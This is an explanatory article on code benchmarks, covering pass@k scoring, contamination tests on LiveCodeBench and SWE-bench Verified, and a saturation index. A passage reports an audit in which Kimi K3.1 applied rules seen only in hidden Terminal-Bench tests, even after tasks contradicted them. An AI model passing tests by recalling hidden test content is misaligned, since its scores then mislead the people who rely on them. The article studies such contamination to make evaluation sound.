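# Contamination, saturation and solve-rate filtering in code benchmarks

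## How code benchmarks score models

A code benchmark is a set of programming problems that measures how well language models write programs. Researchers run the model's program for each problem against that problem's tests, and the model's score is roughly the share of problems it gets right. A benchmark can distinguish between models only while its problems are hard enough for some models to fail where others succeed.

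Several well-known sets no longer meet that condition. One is *SWE-bench Verified*, which has 500 repair tasks from real software projects. On 1 September 2026, the ten best models on the leaderboard published by Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored between 92.0% and 97.0%. Only four tasks separated first place from third, too small a difference to be a good reason to prefer one model to another. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new releases.

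Benchmark builders can make a benchmark harder by removing the problems that current models solve. *VIBEPASS* (2026) started from a pool of contest problems and dropped those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solved within three attempts. The remaining problems are harder, but they reflect the weaknesses of those three models, so the benchmark may overstate the ability of a model with different weaknesses. How much this matters depends on how the benchmark computes its scores.

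### One problem, from statement to verdict

"Short Sort" is an easy programming contest problem whose text is available on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. Three cards with the letters a, b and c lie in a row in some order. The program must read a list of such rows and print YES or NO for each, depending on whether swapping two cards at most once can make the row abc.

The model receives this statement with a worked example and returns a program as text. A grader then runs the program on hidden tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs that the model never sees. EvalScope's *Live-Code-Bench*, a documentation page for an evaluation toolkit, lists five tests for this problem, one of which repeats the worked example, and gives a default limit of six seconds per test. The worked example covers all six orders of the cards. The answer is YES for four and NO for bca and cab, where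 every card is out of place and one swap can't fix the whole row.

A program that prints YES every time passes three of the five tests, because those three contain only rows that already read abc. It still fails the problem, because an attempt scores zero if it gets one line wrong in any test or exceeds the time limit on any run.

This way of grading replaced text comparison, in which researchers measured how closely a model's program matched a reference solution. Text comparison makes little sense when thousands of different programs can do the same job. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) showed that incorrect programs often resembled the reference more closely than working programs did.

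Grading code by running it is only as reliable as the tests. Jain, Han and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench*, varied the number of tests per problem from none to 100. Scores fell as they added tests, because the tests caught more of the wrong programs, and levelled off at about 20 tests. Where a contest site did not publish its tests, they had GPT-4 Turbo write small programs that generate inputs, and they checked those inputs against solutions known to be correct. They also used keyword filters to remove problems with more than one right answer, because a grader that compares output with a single expected answer would fail some correct programs.

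### From attempts to a score

An *attempt* is one program sampled from a model for one problem, and it succeeds only if it passes all the tests. A language model usually chooses each piece of text partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. The *solve rate* is the share of attempts on one problem that succeed. For three problems in their benchmark, Chen and colleagues report probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 that a single attempt by their model Codex would pass.

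The usual headline score is *pass@1*, the score a model can expect with one attempt per problem. It equals the average of the solve rates:

pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

where p₁ is the solve rate on the first problem and N is the number of problems. Here is a made-up case with two models, three problems and four attempts at each.

| Problem | Model A: successes | Model A: solve rate | Model B: successes | Model B: solve rate |
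|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| 2 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| 3 | 0 of 4 | 0% | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| **pass@1** | | **50%** | | **50%** |

Models A and B have the same average score, even though A always solves the first problem and solves the second half the time, while B usually solves each one.

The solve rates in the table are also coarse. Four attempts can give only 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, whatever the true rate. If Codex had made four attempts at each of the three problems above, the problem with a true rate of 0.9 would come out as 100% about two times in three, and usually as 75% otherwise. The 0.17 problem would come out as 0% almost half the time (0.83⁴ ≈ 0.47), and the 0.005 problem nearly always. A problem never solved in four attempts may therefore be one that the model would solve with more retries, or one that is close to hopeless for it. Such errors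 largely cancel when pass@1 is averaged over a few hundred problems, but not when someone uses solve rates to decide which individual problems to keep.

The number of attempts per problem varies widely between papers. Chen and colleagues drew 200 and Jain and colleagues drew 10. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) averages over 8. Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025) drew one in *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, which is enough for a rough pass@1 but leaves each problem's solve rate at either 0 or 100%.

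A related measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Chen and colleagues estimate it from n attempts, of which c succeeded, as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over the problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices in which every attempt fails. Model A, for example, succeeded in two of its four attempts at problem 2. There are six ways to choose two of the four attempts, and only one consists of both failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 5/6, or 83%. With k = 1, the formula gives c/n, the ordinary solve rate. Pass@k can be much higher than the solve rate. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each.

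### HumanEval

Those Codex figures come from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python functions that Chen and colleagues released with their paper. The model is given each function's name, inputs and a description of what it should do, and writes the body. An average of 7.7 tests per problem check the result. The team wrote the problems by hand because the public code they trained on already contained solutions to problems from many other sources.

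By 2025 HumanEval was easy. Sharifloo and colleagues ran six models on its 164 problems and found 113 that all six solved. Claude Sonnet 4 failed two of the 164.

### Contests, ratings and LiveCodeBench

Programming contests supply harder problems. The organisers publish a few new problems at a fixed time, participants race to submit programs, and an automatic judge runs each program against hidden tests. Benchmark builders therefore get new problems with known release dates and ready-made tests, and thousands of participants will complain if a problem statement is unclear.

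LiveCodeBench takes its problems from three contest sites. LeetCode is best known for job-interview practice and labels its problems easy, medium or hard. AtCoder, a Japanese site, runs separate series for beginners and for advanced competitors. Codeforces sorts its contests into divisions, with Divisions 3 and 4 for less experienced competitors.

Codeforces also has the most informative difficulty scale. Each participant has a rating that changes with their results, as in chess, and each problem has a rating on the same scale. *Setting problem difficulties*, a post on the site's forum, cites the rule given by the founder, Mike Mirzayanov: a participant whose rating equals the problem's has an even chance of solving it in a typical round. The post also argues that the rule works poorly for Division 3. The last problem of one such round had a rating of 2600, yet unofficial entrants with that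 rating solved the whole round in about an hour. Presumably too few official entrants could solve the problem for the site to rate it accurately. These ratings describe difficulty for people, which may differ from difficulty for models.

Jain and colleagues used ratings and contest labels to keep harder problems out of LiveCodeBench. They took AtCoder problems only from beginner contests and only up to a difficulty of 500. They took just nine problems from Codeforces, all from Division 3 and 4 contests and rated no higher than 1300. "Hard" in LiveCodeBench therefore means hard for a beginners' contest. They left out tougher problems because nearly every model of the time scored close to zero on them, and problems that every model fails are no more useful for comparing models than problems that every model passes. Even on this easier set, the best model they tested, GPT-4o, solved 88.3% of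 easy problems, 33.2% of medium ones and 4.2% of hard ones.

The overall figure given for GPT-4o is 41.9%, the plain average of those three percentages. Pass@1 should weight each class by its number of problems, which gives about 46%. That four-point difference is larger than the gap between many adjacent models on a leaderboard.

The ceiling on difficulty has probably shortened the benchmark's useful life. On 1 September 2026, the top model on Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* leaderboard, which is also closed to new models, had a score of 90.5%, and the next nine were within three points of it.

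LiveCodeBench became popular because every problem has a date. An evaluator can restrict the test to problems published after a model's *training cutoff*, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. The benchmark has grown through numbered releases, and version 6 holds 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. Evaluators usually run only the 175 problems from January to April 2025. Sharifloo and colleagues used this subset, and *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) was still using it in November 2026. According to systems-analysis.ru, version 6 was still the latest public release in July 2026, so the benchmark had gone more than a year without new problems.

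The label "v6" means different things in different papers. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, uses it for the full 1,055 problems. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* uses it for 454 problems from August 2024 to May 2025, and *PromptCoT 2.0* (2025) for 131 problems from February to May 2025. Scores from different windows are not comparable, so a v6 score without dates is close to useless. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 121 of the 175 recent problems (69%) in tests by Sharifloo and colleagues, but Vals AI, using the full set, reports 60% or 62%, depending on whether the model reasons at length first. The two set-ups may also differ in other ways, so the window may not explain the whole gap.

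### SWE-bench

Unlike contest problems, most paid programming is neither small nor self-contained. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the *SWE-bench* benchmark from everyday software maintenance. They started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 2,294 that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that made at least one test go from failing to passing.

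The model gets the issue, typically a bug report or feature request of about 200 words, and the whole codebase, which averages 438,000 lines. It must produce a patch, a set of edits to the existing files. The grader applies the patch and runs the project's own tests. These are the tests that the original fix made pass and a median of 51 others that check whether the patch broke something else. As with "Short Sort", every test must pass. The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems. SWE-bench Verified, on which the leading models now score above 90%, is a subset of 500 problems that human experts reviewed for OpenAI in 2024.

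An attempt here is usually a long session in which the model searches files, runs commands and edits code through a supporting program called a harness. The score therefore depends on both the model and the harness. Vals AI measured GPT 5.5 at 82.6% with a harness that offers only a command line, and at 76.4% with OpenAI's own Codex tool.

### Two ways to wear out

Contamination occurs when a model is trained on a benchmark's problems, their solutions or close copies, so a high score may partly reflect memory. Saturation occurs when the best models score near the ceiling and the benchmark no longer separates them reliably. It can happen without contamination.

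## Contamination from problems seen in training

A problem is contaminated if the model saw it in training, even if the model can't recite it. A model can still benefit from text it can't recite. *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, by Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, uses the separate term *memorisation* for when someone can extract near-exact copies of training text from a model.

Developers seldom publish their training data, so outsiders usually have to infer exposure from a model's scores or from what it can recall.

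### Grades of exposure

For "Short Sort", the problem about swapping lettered cards, the most direct exposure would be a training text that has the full statement next to a correct program, which the model could copy.

Training data may also contain a problem's solution without the problem statement. Many contestants keep their accepted programs in public repositories, labelled by problem number. Roberts and colleagues point out that this exposure is easy to miss when the problem's text is absent. For a SWE-bench task, any copy of the project made after the fix contains the solution.

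A paraphrase of a problem about cards might use coloured balls instead. Nearly the same program solves both versions, but a search for matching text may not detect the similarity.

Discussion can reveal how to solve a problem without including any code. For "Short Sort", a forum comment that the answer is NO only for bca and cab would be enough to solve it. Release notes can similarly reveal a change to a software project, because they name the functions and options it introduced.

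Training a model on thousands of other puzzles about swaps makes it familiar with that type of problem, but this is not contamination. Familiarity can still make a score misleading if developers train the model narrowly for one benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this "benchmaxxing" and uses "benchleaking" only when the test examples themselves enter training.

It is hard to tell from scores alone whether a model was trained on a benchmark's own problems or on similar ones. Jain and colleagues found that a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 60% on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, but only 26% on LiveCodeBench's easy problems. The model's developers may have trained it on HumanEval or on exercises much like it. Scores on altered tasks are also hard to interpret. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, the coding model Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8%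 of 89 software tasks in their original form and 68.0% after changes to their requirements or starting code, but some of that drop may be because the changes made the tasks harder.

Accuracy also rises with the number of copies of a question in the training text. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) re-analysed results from Hubble, a set of models whose makers inserted benchmark questions and answers into the training text a known number of times and also trained a twin model without the insertions. One copy raised accuracy by about 1 point, 16 copies by 21 points and 256 copies by 40. Hubble's questions test general knowledge and common sense, so the figures may not carry over to code.

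### The date test

Contest problems allow a simple check for contamination because each one has a release date. An evaluator splits the problems into those released before the model's training cutoff and those released after it. The model may have seen any of the earlier problems but should have seen few or none of the later ones. The evaluator then runs the model on both groups under the same conditions and compares pass@1. A sharp drop at the cutoff suggests that exposure raised the score on the earlier problems.

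Jain and colleagues applied this test to models from 2023 and 2024, using 612 LiveCodeBench problems from May 2023 to August 2024. If a developer gave no cutoff for a model, they used its release date. On LeetCode problems, the scores of an instruction-tuned DeepSeek model with 33 billion parameters fell sharply for problems from after August 2023, and GPT-4o's scores fell for problems from after its cutoff that autumn. The base version of the DeepSeek model scored about 60% on problems from May and about 0% on those from September. Codestral, a code model from Mistral, scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones. The results for a model labelled Claude-3S are unclear because the paper lists it both among the models whose scores fell and among those with no significant change.

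These models' scores fell at different times, each close to the model's own cutoff or release. This is good evidence of contamination, since a change in LeetCode's problems would have lowered all the scores at once. Scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly stable, most likely because LeetCode problems and solutions were more common in the training data.

With small samples, the test reliably detects only large drops. Each two-month window held only about 40 LeetCode problems, so the standard error is up to 8 points for one window and about 11 for the difference between two. A drop from 60% to zero is far larger than that error, but a drop of 8 points could be chance.

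Cutoffs are also approximate. Jain and colleagues give GPT-4o's cutoff as October 2023 in one passage and November 2023 in another. Roberts and colleagues note that OpenAI acknowledged training GPT-4 on a small amount of data from after its stated cutoff.

### Codeforces and Project Euler

In March 2023, soon after GPT-4 appeared, the engineer Horace He reported the results of an informal version of the test. GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten of the easiest Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Roberts and colleagues then did a systematic study using Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 and problems from Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles whose answer is usually a single number. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo both had training cutoffs in September 2021, so both collections included problems from before and after the cutoff.

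They also counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public GitHub repositories. If a model had learned solutions from the web, it should do better on problems with many copies online, but only on those from before its training cutoff. They found this pattern on Codeforces after allowing for each problem's difficulty. For problems from before the cutoff, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the count went with 4.5% higher odds that GPT-4's program passed a test, but they found no significant relation for later problems.

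A 4.5% rise in the odds is small, moving an even chance to about 51%. The difference between the two periods matters more, because harder contests after 2021 could lower scores but would not explain why online copies helped only with older problems.

On Project Euler, the rise in the odds before the cutoff was much larger, at 47.8%, which would turn an even chance into about 60%. The models had to give the number without running any code, so many correct answers plausibly came from recall. None of the models solved any of the 73 problems from after the cutoff, so those problems can't be used to tell whether online copies still mattered.

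Roberts and colleagues checked whether the problems had changed by comparing difficulty ratings on both sites, and topic labels on Codeforces, before and after the cutoff. They found no significant difference, but could not rule out an unmeasured factor that affected both exposure and performance.

### When the contests change

A before-and-after comparison of scores does not isolate the effect of memorization, because the two sets of problems also differ in other ways. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) makes this point about older and newer benchmarks.

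*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a harder benchmark built from Codeforces and elite student contests, shows that changing contests could have a large effect. It rated each model on the Codeforces scale, based on which problems the model solved and how difficult those problems were for people. In recent contests, o4-mini-high fell from a peak above 2300 to about 1900, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nearly 600 points and ended at about 1400. The rating of o3-mini also fell sharply.

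Contamination is one possible explanation for the drop in performance. Zheng and colleagues also suggest that contest organisers may have begun to choose problems that defeat language models, to stop contestants from cheating with them, and that contest styles may have drifted anyway. The models' training cutoffs support these explanations. They range from September 2023 for o3-mini to January 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so memorisation alone would probably have caused drops at different times for different models. The rating method corrects for problems that are harder for everyone, but not for problems that are harder only for models.

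*AlgoBench* (2026) tries to separate memory from difficulty by comparing original contest problems with altered versions of them. GPT-4o solved 82.4% of the originals from 2020 and 63.8% of those from 2024, a fall of 18.6 points. Its score on the altered versions fell only 3.5 points, from 44.2% to 40.7%. If the 2024 problems were simply harder, their altered versions should have become harder too, so about 15 points of the fall need another explanation. Memory of the older problems is a good candidate. The altered versions must also be harder in themselves, because GPT-4o still scored 23.1 points lower on them than on the originals for 2024, after its training cutoff.

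Comparing programming languages gives rougher evidence. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) reports that on problems from after its training cutoff, GPT-4o scored 19 points lower in Java (52.0% to 32.8%) and 14 points lower in Scala (35.8% to 21.6%), but stayed level in OCaml and Haskell, which are rare in training data. This is consistent with contamination, but the OCaml and Haskell scores were low from the start and had less room to fall.

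### Measuring the effect on LiveCodeBench

Zhang and Stadie criticise the date test more generally. Their paper is mainly about forecasting, where models answer questions about events. They tested five leading models only on questions whose outcomes came after the models' cutoffs, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still scored significantly better on the older of these questions. A model knows more about the period just before its cutoff, and that knowledge becomes outdated.

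Staleness probably matters less for contest problems, which seldom depend on recent events, but the logic of the criticism applies to code as well. The score on old problems combines ability and memory:

score before cutoff = ability on those problems + gain from exposure

A model's score on new problems measures only its ability on those problems. Estimating how well it would have done on the old ones without seeing them in training requires a further assumption. For the same reason, a score that stays level across the training cutoff does not prove that the model is uncontaminated, because easier contests after the cutoff could hide the loss of memorised answers.

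Zhang and Stadie address this by comparing the model with others whose exposure does not change at the same date. On LiveCodeBench, they used models with cutoffs in 2025, which could have trained on problems from both sides of an older model's cutoff. A change in the newer models' scores at that older cutoff should therefore mostly reflect differences in problem difficulty. In a hypothetical example, an older model falls from 50% to 35% at its cutoff, while the newer models fall from 80% to 74%. Harder problems would account for 6 points of the older model's 15-point fall, and the other 9 would be the estimate of contamination.

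Within 160 days either side of the cutoff, the estimated gain was 9.0 points for GPT-4o and 9.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Zhang and Stadie repeated the calculation at other dates, they found no significant gain. This is the best measurement of contamination on LiveCodeBench so far, because it largely removes the effect of changing contests. It is still imprecise. At one date with no cutoff, the estimate was 12.8 points, which they attribute to a window that runs past the end of the data. The method also assumes that harder problems lower old and new models' scores by about the same number of points, which may not be true if the new models are much stronger.

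The figures apply only near the cutoff. Solutions to problems from the last weeks before it have had little time to appear online, so the gain on older problems could be larger.

*InteractBench* (2026) tested six more recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on contest problems from different years and found that their scores changed only gradually with the year of the problem. But each point on its curves is the average over all problems from one year onward, so a sharp drop in one year would appear as a gradual decline over several.

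### Asking models what they remember

Evaluators can also look for benchmark material in a model's output. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes one such search. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. It had each task's identifier, description, tests and reference fix, and up to 15 turns to try different prompts. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the tested model had revealed. When recall was strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself.

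All three models reproduced fixes or details of the task descriptions for some tasks. OpenAI published one example of strong recall for each model but no count of affected tasks, and some of the examples are stronger evidence of contamination than others.

The Gemini example is the most convincing. Given only the identifier of a task from Django, a web framework, Gemini returned the fault, the corrected pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers of the change. Gemini very likely saw the fix in training, but it may have learned it from Django's own history rather than from the benchmark, because the identifier contains the number of the original pull request.

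GPT-5.2 reproduced another Django fix, but the prompt included a hint that a login function should not query the database when the username is missing. A good programmer could guess most of the fix from that. The better evidence of contamination is that GPT-5.2 added the same check for a missing password, which was in the real fix but not in the hint.

Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a comment and several lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library. The fix was to delete those lines, and the prompt had already explained the purpose of the fix. The lines were already in Astropy's public code, and any model that attempts the task can read them in the codebase. The example proves that the model was exposed to Astropy, but it is weak evidence that the model had seen the fix.

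OpenAI's suspicions began with GPT-5.2's ordinary attempts. The model solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible, including one whose tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, and it decided to include it. This came from knowledge of Django's release notes, and the model need not have seen the benchmark task. The knowledge still raised its score, because a programmer working before version 4.1 could not have had it. (OpenAI's separate audit of faulty tests explains why such tasks exist at all.)

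OpenAI also checked SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of repair tasks, for contamination. It found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete fix word for word.

### What recall proves

Exact recall of text that is not in the prompt proves that the model was exposed to it. Failure to recall does not rule out exposure, because another prompt might have elicited the text and because exposure can help a model that cannot recite anything. Recall also does not show how many problems the model would have failed without exposure.

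*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* illustrates all three points. It tests base models, which have had general pre-training but not the later training that turns them into assistants. The evaluators gave each model some solved examples and a problem, and let it continue writing after its answer. On HumanEval, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote the next four problems in the test set, in order, with their reference solutions, including a misspelling of "example". Over many such runs it reproduced 158 of the 164 problems (96%) in full, compared with 74% for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base and 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

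ERNIE reproduced only 6% of HumanEval+, although HumanEval+ contains the same problems as HumanEval. The evaluators counted a problem only if both its statement and its reference solution matched, and the reference solutions probably differ between the two benchmarks. A low count under this rule is therefore weak evidence that a model did not see the problems in training.

To estimate the effect on scores, the evaluators marked every reproduced problem as wrong. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100% to 3.7%, because only six problems still counted as correct. This is a worst-case estimate, since a capable model could have solved many of the other 158 without having seen them.

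Evidence that memory changes a model's behavior is more useful for judging a benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites an audit of Kimi K3.1 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. In 23% of its attempts, the model stated rules that appeared only in the hidden tests, while its predecessor never did. When auditors edited a task to contradict one of these rules, the model kept applying the old rule, so it was not relying only on the instructions.

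*BenchChecker* (2026) tries to measure the effect of contamination on SWE-bench Verified scores by removing the tasks that a model appears to have seen. Of the ten leading systems it examined, the seven that used Claude 4 models lost 8% to 11% of their original scores, so a score of 70% would become roughly 63%. On repairs that take a person one to four hours, the scores of all ten systems fell by more than 20%. The paper concludes that models rely more on memory for harder bugs. That is plausible, but the removed tasks may also have been easier than those that remained.

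### How a date window expires

LiveCodeBench's dates guard against contamination only while the benchmark has problems from after a model's cutoff.

LiveCodeBench no longer has any public problems released after the training cutoffs of current models. Its latest public problems date from April 2025, while Zhang and Stadie list cutoffs of August 2025 for GPT-5.4, December 2025 for GPT-5.5 and January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7. Developers may have kept the problems out of their training data, but the dates can no longer rule out exposure. The date test also fails for these models, because it needs problems from before and after the cutoff. The best contamination measurements on LiveCodeBench therefore concern models as old as GPT-4o.

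Researchers still use the window from January to April 2025. *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* tested GPT-5.6-Sol on problems from that window and cited their recency as a reason for less concern about contamination. But GPT-5.6-Sol is newer than GPT-5.5, so its training cutoff is presumably no earlier than December 2025. That cutoff would also cover the study's second benchmark, which uses code from May to September 2025. Recency protected the models of early 2025, but it is a poor argument for a model from late 2026. Exposure may also differ between the old and new models in the same comparison.

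LiveCodeBench Pro collects problems more strictly but has the same limit. Zheng and colleagues capture each problem during the live contest, before any solutions appear online. This protects tests run straight away, but a model trained a year later may have seen the problem and its published solutions. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), the benchmark received new problems every quarter until its last public set, which covers July to September 2025. Anyone who wants a clean test of a 2026 model has to apply the same procedure to later contests. Among repair benchmarks, SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live still add tasks.

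Some studies acknowledge that they use old problems. In *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?*, Jha and Jha (2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 315 Codeforces problems from before both models' training cutoffs. They say their scores measure retrieval and reasoning combined. That is also the safest way to interpret a current model's score on LiveCodeBench.

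## Saturation and how to measure it

Contamination makes a single model's score hard to interpret. Saturation makes it hard to compare the scores of several models.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) classifies a benchmark as saturated only if the top models' scores are statistically alike and close to the benchmark's observed ceiling. Scores are statistically alike if chance could plausibly produce the gap between them. The ceiling is the highest score that models seem able to reach, which may be below 100%. High scores alone are not enough, because a test can still separate models that all score well. If the five best models scored 99%, 97%, 95%, 93% and 91% on a test with 10,000 problems, the test would still rank them reliably.

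### Stagnation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark stagnated if the top models are tied but still well below the ceiling. The models may share a weakness, the measurements may be too noisy to separate them, or the benchmark may have faults. Akhtar and colleagues give the example of LiveBench, a general test whose makers regularly update its questions. Its five best models were within 1.1 points of each other, at about 79%.

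A stagnated benchmark, unlike a saturated one, may become useful again without any change to its problems. In slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) mention the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, where stagnation ended after a breakthrough in model design.

Some stagnation may be permanent. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that every task has a maximum reliability, which depends on how far the prompt determines the answer. No model can be right every time when asked for a poem, because much depends on the reader's taste. The maximum is 100% for a completely specified program, provided that any program that passes the tests counts as correct. Across several kinds of benchmarks, Majumdar found that top scores were near 100% on the saturated mathematics sets but clustered well below the maximum score on most writing sets.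 This fits the theory, but a weakness in writing shared by current models would produce the same pattern.

If models tie well below 100% on a code benchmark, either they still have room to improve or broken problems limit how high they can score.

### Human-level scores

A benchmark can still distinguish between models that have surpassed human experts. PhD experts score 65% on the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond, according to *LiveCodeBench Benchmark*, a leaderboard page from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Models scoring 70% and 85% would both beat the experts, but the benchmark would still separate them, because a 15-point gap on 198 questions is far too large to be chance. Akhtar and colleagues leave human scores out of their definition of saturation for this reason, and because human baselines are often missing or inconsistently measured.

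### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues also propose an index from 0 to 1 that rises as the top scores get closer together. They calculate it from only the best score s₁, the fifth-best score s₅ and the number of problems n. They chose the fifth-best score because most leaderboards cover only about five to seven recent, strong models.

The first step is the standard error of each score, which is roughly how much the score would vary if the benchmark had used a different sample of similar problems:

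SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n_eff ), with n_eff = n^α

Here n_eff is the *effective size* of the benchmark, and the exponent α ranges from 0 to 1. With α = 1, every problem counts in full. The default, α = 0.5, takes the square root of the number of problems, so 10,000 problems count as 100.

The two errors combine into the standard error of the gap:

SE_gap = √( s₁(1 − s₁) / n_eff + s₅(1 − s₅) / n_eff )

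Dividing the gap by this error gives the normalised gap R, and the index S follows from R:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_gap

S = exp(−R²)

If the first and fifth models have the same score, R is 0 and S is 1. When the gap between them equals one standard error, S is 0.37, and at two standard errors it is 0.02. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very high when S is at least 0.9, high from 0.7, moderate from 0.3, low from 0.01, and very low below that.

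### A worked case

Suppose a benchmark has 175 problems, as many as LiveCodeBench has from January to April 2025, and the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 87%.

| | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective size | 13.2 | 175 |
| Standard error of the gap | 11.9 points | 3.3 points |
| R | 0.42 | 1.53 |
| S | 0.84 (high) | 0.10 (low) |

The same scores lead to opposite conclusions. The label "low" is also easy to misread, because a benchmark can be well within the "low" range and still not reliably separate its top models. By the usual 95% standard, a gap is statistically significant only if R exceeds 1.96, which corresponds to an S of about 0.02. So even with α = 1, the first and fifth models are not reliably different.

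### What the choice of α assumes

Setting α = 1 gives the textbook formula, which treats the problems as independent draws from a larger pool. Setting α = 0.5 assumes that 175 problems provide only as much information as 13 independent ones. That could be realistic if the benchmark consisted of about 13 groups of near-copies, where a model that solved one problem in a group would solve the rest.

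Akhtar and colleagues don't claim this. Their reason is practical. The benchmarks they studied range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with α = 1 the errors on the largest would be so small that those benchmarks would hardly ever count as saturated. But large benchmarks should have small errors, since precision is the main reason to make a benchmark large.

The table below shows how much this choice affects the index. For four benchmarks they use as examples, it gives their published value and the value that the same gaps and errors produce with α = 1. MATH-500 is a set of competition mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam is a set of difficult expert questions.

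| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth | S with α = 0.5 | S with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the top-ranked model answered about 285 more questions correctly than the fifth-ranked model. With α = 0.5, R is 1.23, so the two models would be statistically indistinguishable by the 95% standard, which is hard to believe. With α = 1, R is about 8.7. The same change in α moves LiveCodeBench from high saturation to very low.

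Akhtar and colleagues tested how sensitive the index is to α across all their benchmarks. The order of the benchmarks hardly changed between α = 0.5 and α = 1, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% stayed in the same category, though they note that most moves were to a neighbouring one. The index is therefore much more reliable for comparing how crowded two benchmarks are at the top than for deciding whether either is saturated.

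There is some reason to use an α below 1, because the textbook formula accounts only for chance in the selection of problems. Scores also vary with the prompt, the time limit and the harness, and adding problems doesn't remove that variation. An evaluator could estimate it directly by running the same model under several set-ups, which would be more convincing than shrinking every benchmark by the same rule.

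Whatever the value of α, the formula also doesn't account for the fact that all the models attempt the same problems. In the worked case, the first model solves about 161 problems and the fifth about 152. If the first solves everything the fifth does and nine more, the two models differ on only nine problems, and the first solves all of them. Two equally good models would produce a split that uneven about once in 256 times, so the difference is probably real. If instead each model solves many problems that the other fails, a lead of nine could easily be due to chance. An evaluator needs results for individual problems to tell these cases apart, but most leaderboards publish only averages.

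### The missing ceiling

The definition of saturation has two parts, but the index measures only whether the top scores are close together. Akhtar and colleagues estimate the ceiling as the best score so far, so the best model and any model tied with it are always at the estimated ceiling.

This is why LiveBench, at about 79%, has a higher index than MATH-500, where the five best models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that reliable estimates of a benchmark's ceiling are rare and that stagnation and saturation are often hard to tell apart. Anyone who uses S to decide whether to retire a benchmark should also look at the top score.

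### Sixty benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks. They chose most of them from benchmarks that appeared in at least five of 61 technical reports and similar documents that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They added others, such as multilingual sets, to fill gaps. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's top five scores, along with properties such as age, size, language and format.

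With α = 0.5, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9. It is fair to say that "nearly half" are crowded at the top, but that count includes stagnated benchmarks and would change with α.

Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, rising from 42.9% of those released in the previous two years to 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but when Akhtar and colleagues put all the properties into one regression, age and test-set size had the most consistent effects. They suggest that developers gradually optimise their models for a fixed test. The data can't confirm this, and steady improvement in the models would produce the same pattern.

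The finding on size follows partly from how the index is defined, because more problems mean a smaller standard error and so a lower S for the same scores. If the benchmark in the worked case had 1,055 problems instead of 175, its index at α = 0.5 would fall from 0.84 to 0.65, although the models' scores would be no further apart. The correlation is therefore not independent evidence for building larger tests, though the advice is sound because larger tests do separate models better.

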